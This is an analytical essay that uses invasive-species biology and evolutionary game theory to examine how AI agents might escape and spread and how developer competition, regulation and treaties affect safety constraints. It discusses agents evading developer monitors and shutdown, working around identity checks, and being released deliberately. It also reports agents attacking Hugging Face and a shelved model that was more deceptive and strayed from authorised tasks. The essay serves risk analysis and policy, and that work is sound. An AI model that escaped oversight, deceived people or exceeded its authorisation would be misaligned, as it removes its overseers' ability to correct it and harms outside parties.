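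Introduced species can also gain enemies over time. Mitchell and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, estimated that plants introduced 400 years ago had six times as many diseases in their new range as plants introduced 40 years ago. People sometimes speed this up by importing an enemy. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites estimates that 61% of the organisms released against weeds established themselves and 32% brought the weed under control. It also finds that 8.4% of the released organisms harmed other plants to some degree and 0.8% seriously damaged those plants' populations.

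Liu and Stiling (2006), in *Testing the enemy release hypothesis*, found that introduced plants lost mainly the insects that specialise in eating them and fewer of those that eat many kinds of plant. An AI agent that leaves its developer's systems similarly escapes the defences specific to that developer's agents, such as monitors that read its reasoning and engineers who can switch it off. It still faces general defences, such as banks' fraud checks and cloud companies' identity checks.

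Applied to AI agents, Keane and Crawley's first condition means that an agent gains from leaving its monitors only if they were holding it back. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for six days from inside the company's own systems, so escaping those monitors would have gained them little during that time. Better monitoring inside a company increases what an agent gains by leaving, which makes it more important to prevent agents from getting out.

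### Deliberate release, reasoning and patches

An agent's chances may be much better if somebody releases it on purpose. According to a National Academies report, about 10% of insect species introduced to a new range establish themselves, compared with about 33% of those that people select and release to control pests. Besides choosing a suitable agent, a person who wanted it to survive could rent its first machines, open its accounts and restart it whenever it failed, which would carry it through the first two stages.

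Domesticated species, to which *The Selfish Machine* compares AI systems under development, can still become pests. *Biological Invasions* gives the example of feral pigs, a farm animal that became a serious problem in new lands. Roy and colleagues point out that many invasive species arrived because somebody wanted them.

The largest difference between AI agents and introduced species is that an agent can reason about the people trying to stop it. Hendrycks makes this point about nuclear accidents, in which radiation may spread but does not plan around efforts to contain it. Weeds don't plan either, and a weed population may need many generations to evolve resistance to a herbicide, while an agent that reads about a new identity check can look for a way around it the same day.

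Defenders can reason too, and when a software company fixes a flaw, every machine that installs the fix is protected against all agents that relied on that flaw, including ones that have not arrived yet. Native animals have no equivalent, because each species must evolve its own defence against a new poison. The speed of patching therefore matters as much as the agent's ability to adapt, and machines that are never updated remain vulnerable to agents that have failed everywhere else.

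### When one success is enough

When the success rate is low, any particular escape will probably fail, but the total risk can still be high. Suppose each escape has a 0.1% chance of leading to a spreading population that does $1 billion of damage. The average damage is $1 million per escape, so it would be worth paying up to that amount to prevent one, even though 999 out of 1,000 would not have spread.

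Roy and colleagues estimate that biological invasions cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019. That averages about $11 million for each of the 37,000 established alien species, although most of them are not known to cause harm. Management accounted for only 8% of the total, and nearly all of the rest was damage to people's livelihoods, health and food supply.

A record of failures is also weak evidence of safety. If 100 agents escaped and none established itself, the chance of success per escape could still be 3%, because 100 straight failures would then happen about 5% of the time. At that rate, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 escapes succeeded. The record would rule out a rate as high as the 50% found for introduced vertebrates, but it could not distinguish 3% from 0.01%.

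Roy and colleagues conclude that prevention and preparedness are the most cost-effective responses to invasive species. Prevention has worked especially well on islands, where there are few routes in. Most attempts to eradicate or contain an established invader in seas and connected waterways have failed. The internet is more like a connected waterway than an island, since an agent removed from one network can return from another. Weak border inspection in one country also undermines inspection in its neighbours, and 83% of countries have no law specifically about invasive species.

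## Selection between developers, markets and nations

AI agents compete with one another, and so do the developers that run them, the markets they are sold in and the nations that regulate them. A constraint that puts an agent at a disadvantage among its neighbours could therefore still spread if groups with many constrained agents grow faster than groups with few. Biologists call selection that acts within and between groups at the same time multilevel selection. However, some of the benefit of a developer's constraints may go to its rivals' customers, much as a country that pays for careful border inspections also protects its neighbours.

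### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose developers A and B each run 100 agents, of which 80 are constrained at A and 20 at B. Constrained agents improve their developer's reputation, which brings work to all of its agents. If x is the share of a developer's agents that are constrained, each of its unconstrained agents leaves 1 + x successors and each constrained agent leaves 0.9 + x.

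| | Developer A | Developer B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained agents at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Constrained agents after one round | 136 of 172 (79.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 158 of 290 (54.5%) |

The share of constrained agents falls at each developer but rises overall, because developer A grows by 72% and developer B by only 18%. In *Cooperation and multilevel selection*, Khan relates this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

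The Price equation, which Harris used to separate selection from imperfect inheritance, can also separate the two levels of selection. Let z be the overall share of constrained agents, z_g their share in group g, W_g the average number of successors per agent in that group, and W̄ the average over all agents. If every successor keeps its parent's type, the change in z is

Δz = Cov(W_g, z_g) / W̄ + E[Cov_g(w, z)] / W̄

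The first term is positive if groups with more constrained agents grow faster. The second is the association between being constrained and leaving successors within each group, averaged over the groups. In the example, the first term adds 5.6 percentage points and the second subtracts 1.1, giving the rise of 4.5 points.

This gain is temporary. If nothing else changes, the constrained share peaks at about 69% after seven rounds and then falls towards zero, because by then nearly all agents belong to A, where the constrained share shrinks every round. The constraint lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, for example when groups split or unsuccessful developers adopt the rules of successful ones.

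### Many small groups or a few large ones

In Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 model of group structure, individuals reproduce inside groups, and those that do better reproduce more. When a group reaches its maximum size, it usually loses a member at random, but occasionally it splits in two and replaces another group. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, so individual reproduction leads to selection between groups.

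Let b be the benefit of an altruistic act to someone else and c its cost to the individual that performs it. If selection is weak and groups rarely split, selection favours cooperation when

b / c > 1 + n / m

where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Maximum group size | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 21 |
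| 5 | 1,000 | 201 |
| 3 | 1,000 | About 334 |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI developers, and each can run far more than 1,000 agents. If these agents reproduced independently, as the individuals in the model do, a constraint could spread this way only if it benefited the group enormously.

However, a developer can give all its agents the same rules, which no group in the model can do. If the agents don't vary, the within-group term in the Price equation is zero, and only competition between developers matters. Large size is then no obstacle. But variation can return, as it did in July 2026 when goals spread among OpenAI's agents on their message board.

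The model also assumes that every group competes equally with every other, which *The cancellation effect at the group level* identifies as common in such models. AI developers don't compete this evenly, because export controls and national rules divide their markets. If careful developers mostly compete with one another, each gains partly at the others' expense, so carefulness spreads less.

### Disputes over group selection

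Early group-selection theorists reasoned that cooperation spreads because cooperative groups are fitter. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out that this neglects selection within groups, where selfish individuals do better. Modern versions of the theory include selection both between and within groups, and are mathematically equivalent to kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives that also carry it. Some biologists therefore see no need for a separate theory of group selection. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, consider what each approach explains despite this equivalence. Both approaches lead to a similar conclusion for AI agents. Exact copies are perfect relatives, so a constraint can spread among them if it helps the copies as a group more than it harms them.

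Researchers disagree about whether human cooperation needed competition between groups. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) simulated groups that sometimes fought, with the more cooperative group more likely to win and replace the loser. This sustained cooperation in much larger groups when members could punish defectors than when they could not, because punishers are at only a small disadvantage once defectors are rare. In the five-player public goods game with 1% defectors, that disadvantage is a hundredth of the one contributors face when nobody punishes, so competition between groups has much less to offset.

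Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, produced cooperation in simulations without competition between groups. Punishers could let some offences pass, those they punished could learn to contribute, and everyone belonged to several groups. These assumptions seem more realistic than requiring punishers to punish every offence, and the result weakens the case that punishment needs group competition to survive.

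Competition between groups may still affect which rules survive. Since punishment preserves bad customs as readily as good ones, *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that competition between groups is needed to select the customs that benefit the group. The losing group need not die out, because its members can move away or copy a more admired group.

*Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that, in experiments, competition between groups greatly increased people's contributions to a public good. It also raised average earnings, which fines often fail to do. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that competition increased punishment of defectors but not of cooperators.

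Group competition does not necessarily protect people outside the group. A developer gains if its agents are honest with its own customers and with one another. It may also gain if they take data from outsiders, and group selection would then favour that too. Safety rules that protect outsiders spread through group competition only if outsiders can reward or penalise the developer.

### When unsafe speed pays

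The computer scientists The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and their colleagues have modelled competition between developers as a race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each developer either follows safety precautions, at some expense, or ignores them and advances faster. A developer that ignores them risks a setback, such as an accident, that wipes out its gains, and the risk rises the more often it ignores them.

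If the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn or spend along the way, the outcome depends on the speed s of reckless developers relative to careful ones and the chance r that recklessness ends in a setback. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a careful winner. A reckless developer that is 1.5 times as fast earns 150 over the same time if it avoids a setback. Two equally fast developers split the prize on average, and a careful developer racing a reckless one gets nothing.

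| Chance of a setback | Each earns if both are careful | Each earns if both are reckless | A reckless developer earns against a careful one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Recklessness spreads, and developers are better off for it |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Recklessness spreads, and developers are worse off for it |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Carefulness spreads once about 18% of developers are careful |

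When r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in this example, developers do better if all are careful than if all are reckless. But if careful and reckless developers are equally common, careful ones have the advantage only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these values, competition favors recklessness even though developers would do better if all were careful. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later summary of this work, concludes that only this middle region needs regulation.

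That conclusion counts only the developers' own gains and losses. At a 20% risk, recklessness earns each developer 10 more than carefulness would. If it also caused outsiders more than 10 in harm per developer, society would be better off without it. Counting this harm makes the region that needs regulation larger.

Sanctions can also be too strong. When careful and reckless developers are equally common, a fine on recklessness has to exceed about 31 to give careful developers the advantage at a 50% risk, and 65 at a 20% risk. A regulator unsure of the risk might set the fine at 70 to deter recklessness in both cases, but at a 20% risk each developer would end up with 50 instead of 60. If nobody else was in danger, the regulator would be blocking a useful innovation.

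*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports a way to avoid this problem. In its models, sanctioning only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment reduces unsafe conduct in the middle region without over-regulation elsewhere. Regulators could also reward careful developers, an option that *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) examines alongside punishment.

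These models show how speed and risk interact, but not which region real developers are in. *To regulate or not* used modelling because there was too little data. Since then, several developers have accepted losses or delays for the sake of a constraint, which gives a rough idea of how much restraint sets developers back.

### A customer that would not accept limits

Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its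 removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. The dissenting judge, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. In a related case, another federal judge had ruled in August that the government wanted to make an example of the company, and that ruling still stood when the appeals court decided. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

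A visible constraint can attract partners who fear that an agent might harm them. The same kind of constraint drove the defence department away from Claude, because the department feared that Claude might refuse its requests.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but its revenue still grew very fast. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI (Bianews, *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元*, 2026). It reached about $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026).

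These figures show that a developer can lose a very large customer over a constraint and still outgrow its main rival. They don't show that the constraint helped, since Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. If the dispute reduced revenue by $5 billion a year, the loss would be about 6% of the October run rate, which would matter if it lasted for many rounds. A company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same decision. Anthropic still treated the conflict as a danger to its business, warning in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

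### Models held back

Developers also restrain themselves by delaying a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so its new flagship was only weeks late. Nobody has published how much the delay cost in sales.

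In November 2026 Anthropic announced a longer delay. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

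Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

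The two assessments can both be right because they measure different things. A company that starts training six weeks late may release its product about six weeks late and lose customers in the meantime, while its research hardly slows. The delay gives the company time to secure and align one model but does little to slow the field.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news. But the same essay contained many other announcements, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed any of them.

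A developer that holds back for longer may lose its lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. If the strongest developers paused for more than three months while others continued, users could soon get equally capable models whose safety training anyone can remove.

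The known cases also come mostly from leading companies, which can best afford restraint. A small developer that went bankrupt after turning down a contract would attract less attention, so these cases probably understate the potential cost of restraint.

### Copying a successful rival's rules

Competition can also spread a constraint if other developers copy the one that adopts it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason. He writes that after a few do, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Human groups copy admired neighbours in a similar way, and the practice can spread without any company going out of business.

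The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, so it is hard to know how strong the effect is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. A more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to be worth copying. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to move faster as well as more safely. Copying also favours constraints that recruits or customers can see, so rivals have little reason to adopt a rule that protects third parties and makes the product slower.

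### Why a developer might ask for a law

A law can remove the disadvantage of restraint by requiring it of everyone. In the replicator equation, reducing every competitor's fitness by the same proportion leaves their shares unchanged. Suppose five developers start with equal shares, and a safety rule makes each developer that follows it grow 10% less per round.

| Developers that follow the rule | Share of each one that follows it, after 10 rounds | Share of each one that does not |
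|---|---|---|
| One of five | 8% | 23% |
| Four of five | 15% | 42% |
| All five | 20% | None |

The dangerous case is the second row, where four out of five developers comply and the remaining one ends up with 42% of the market, more than it would gain if most of its rivals were unconstrained too. A developer therefore has the most to gain from escaping a rule when nearly all its rivals follow it.

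*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of the largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another in September 2026. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord created no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. In the race models, by contrast, commitments work because developers that break them face a sanction.

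Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments by the developer
- outside testing and audits
- independent evaluators inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next one
- government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable

Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses new models for research. If a company waits alone, its rivals can use their newest models for research immediately, so a long wait puts it at a greater disadvantage than a short one. A legally required wait would apply to its rivals too. The AI Futures Project estimates that a required wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar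 work by three and a half to five months.

The details of safety rules determine whether they change any developer's incentives. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require government evaluation of models before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline. If the evaluator had too few staff to keep up, evaluation would become a formality for the fastest developers, whom the rule most needs to slow.

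### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes fixed costs that large developers can afford but companies with many small custom models cannot.

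This objection is right that a fixed compliance cost burdens small developers more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. A rule meant to select careful developers would then select large ones, whether or not they were careful. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. An exemption protects competition but leaves part of the market open to unconstrained agents.

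Liability adjusts better to size, since a developer pays for the harm it causes instead of a fixed fee. In the race model, it works like a fine proportional to the damage. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside regulation, so a company could follow the new rules and still owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If recklessness carries a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than its full value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, and liability deters it a tenth as much as it should.

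Governments also influence competition through what they buy. A procurement rule can require audits and safeguards, which rewards developers that already have them. The "any lawful use" terms did the opposite by requiring developers to sell without certain limits. Different parts of one government can set opposite requirements.

### Competition between nations

A national law does not cover foreign developers, so it puts the whole country in the position of the four developers that followed the rule while the fifth did not. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would slow companies by three and a half to five months. If it slowed only American companies, it would use up between about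 30% and 80% of that lead.

Amodei thinks this leaves enough room for reasonable precautions. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that anyone will learn to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. They would therefore pause AI research, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take, which neither side can measure.

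An international agreement has no court to impose fines, but each side can threaten to resume the race. The race model gives an idea of when that threat would work. At a 50% risk of a setback, each side earns 50 while both are careful. A side that secretly cheats earns 75, but only 37.5 if the other side notices in time and starts racing too. If the chance of being noticed in time is d, cheating is unprofitable when

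75 · (1 − d) + 37.5 · d < 50

which means that d must be above two-thirds. At a 60% risk, the cheater earns 60 if nobody notices and 30 otherwise, so a one-in-three chance is enough. The more dangerous each side believes recklessness to be for itself, the less accurate the inspections have to be.
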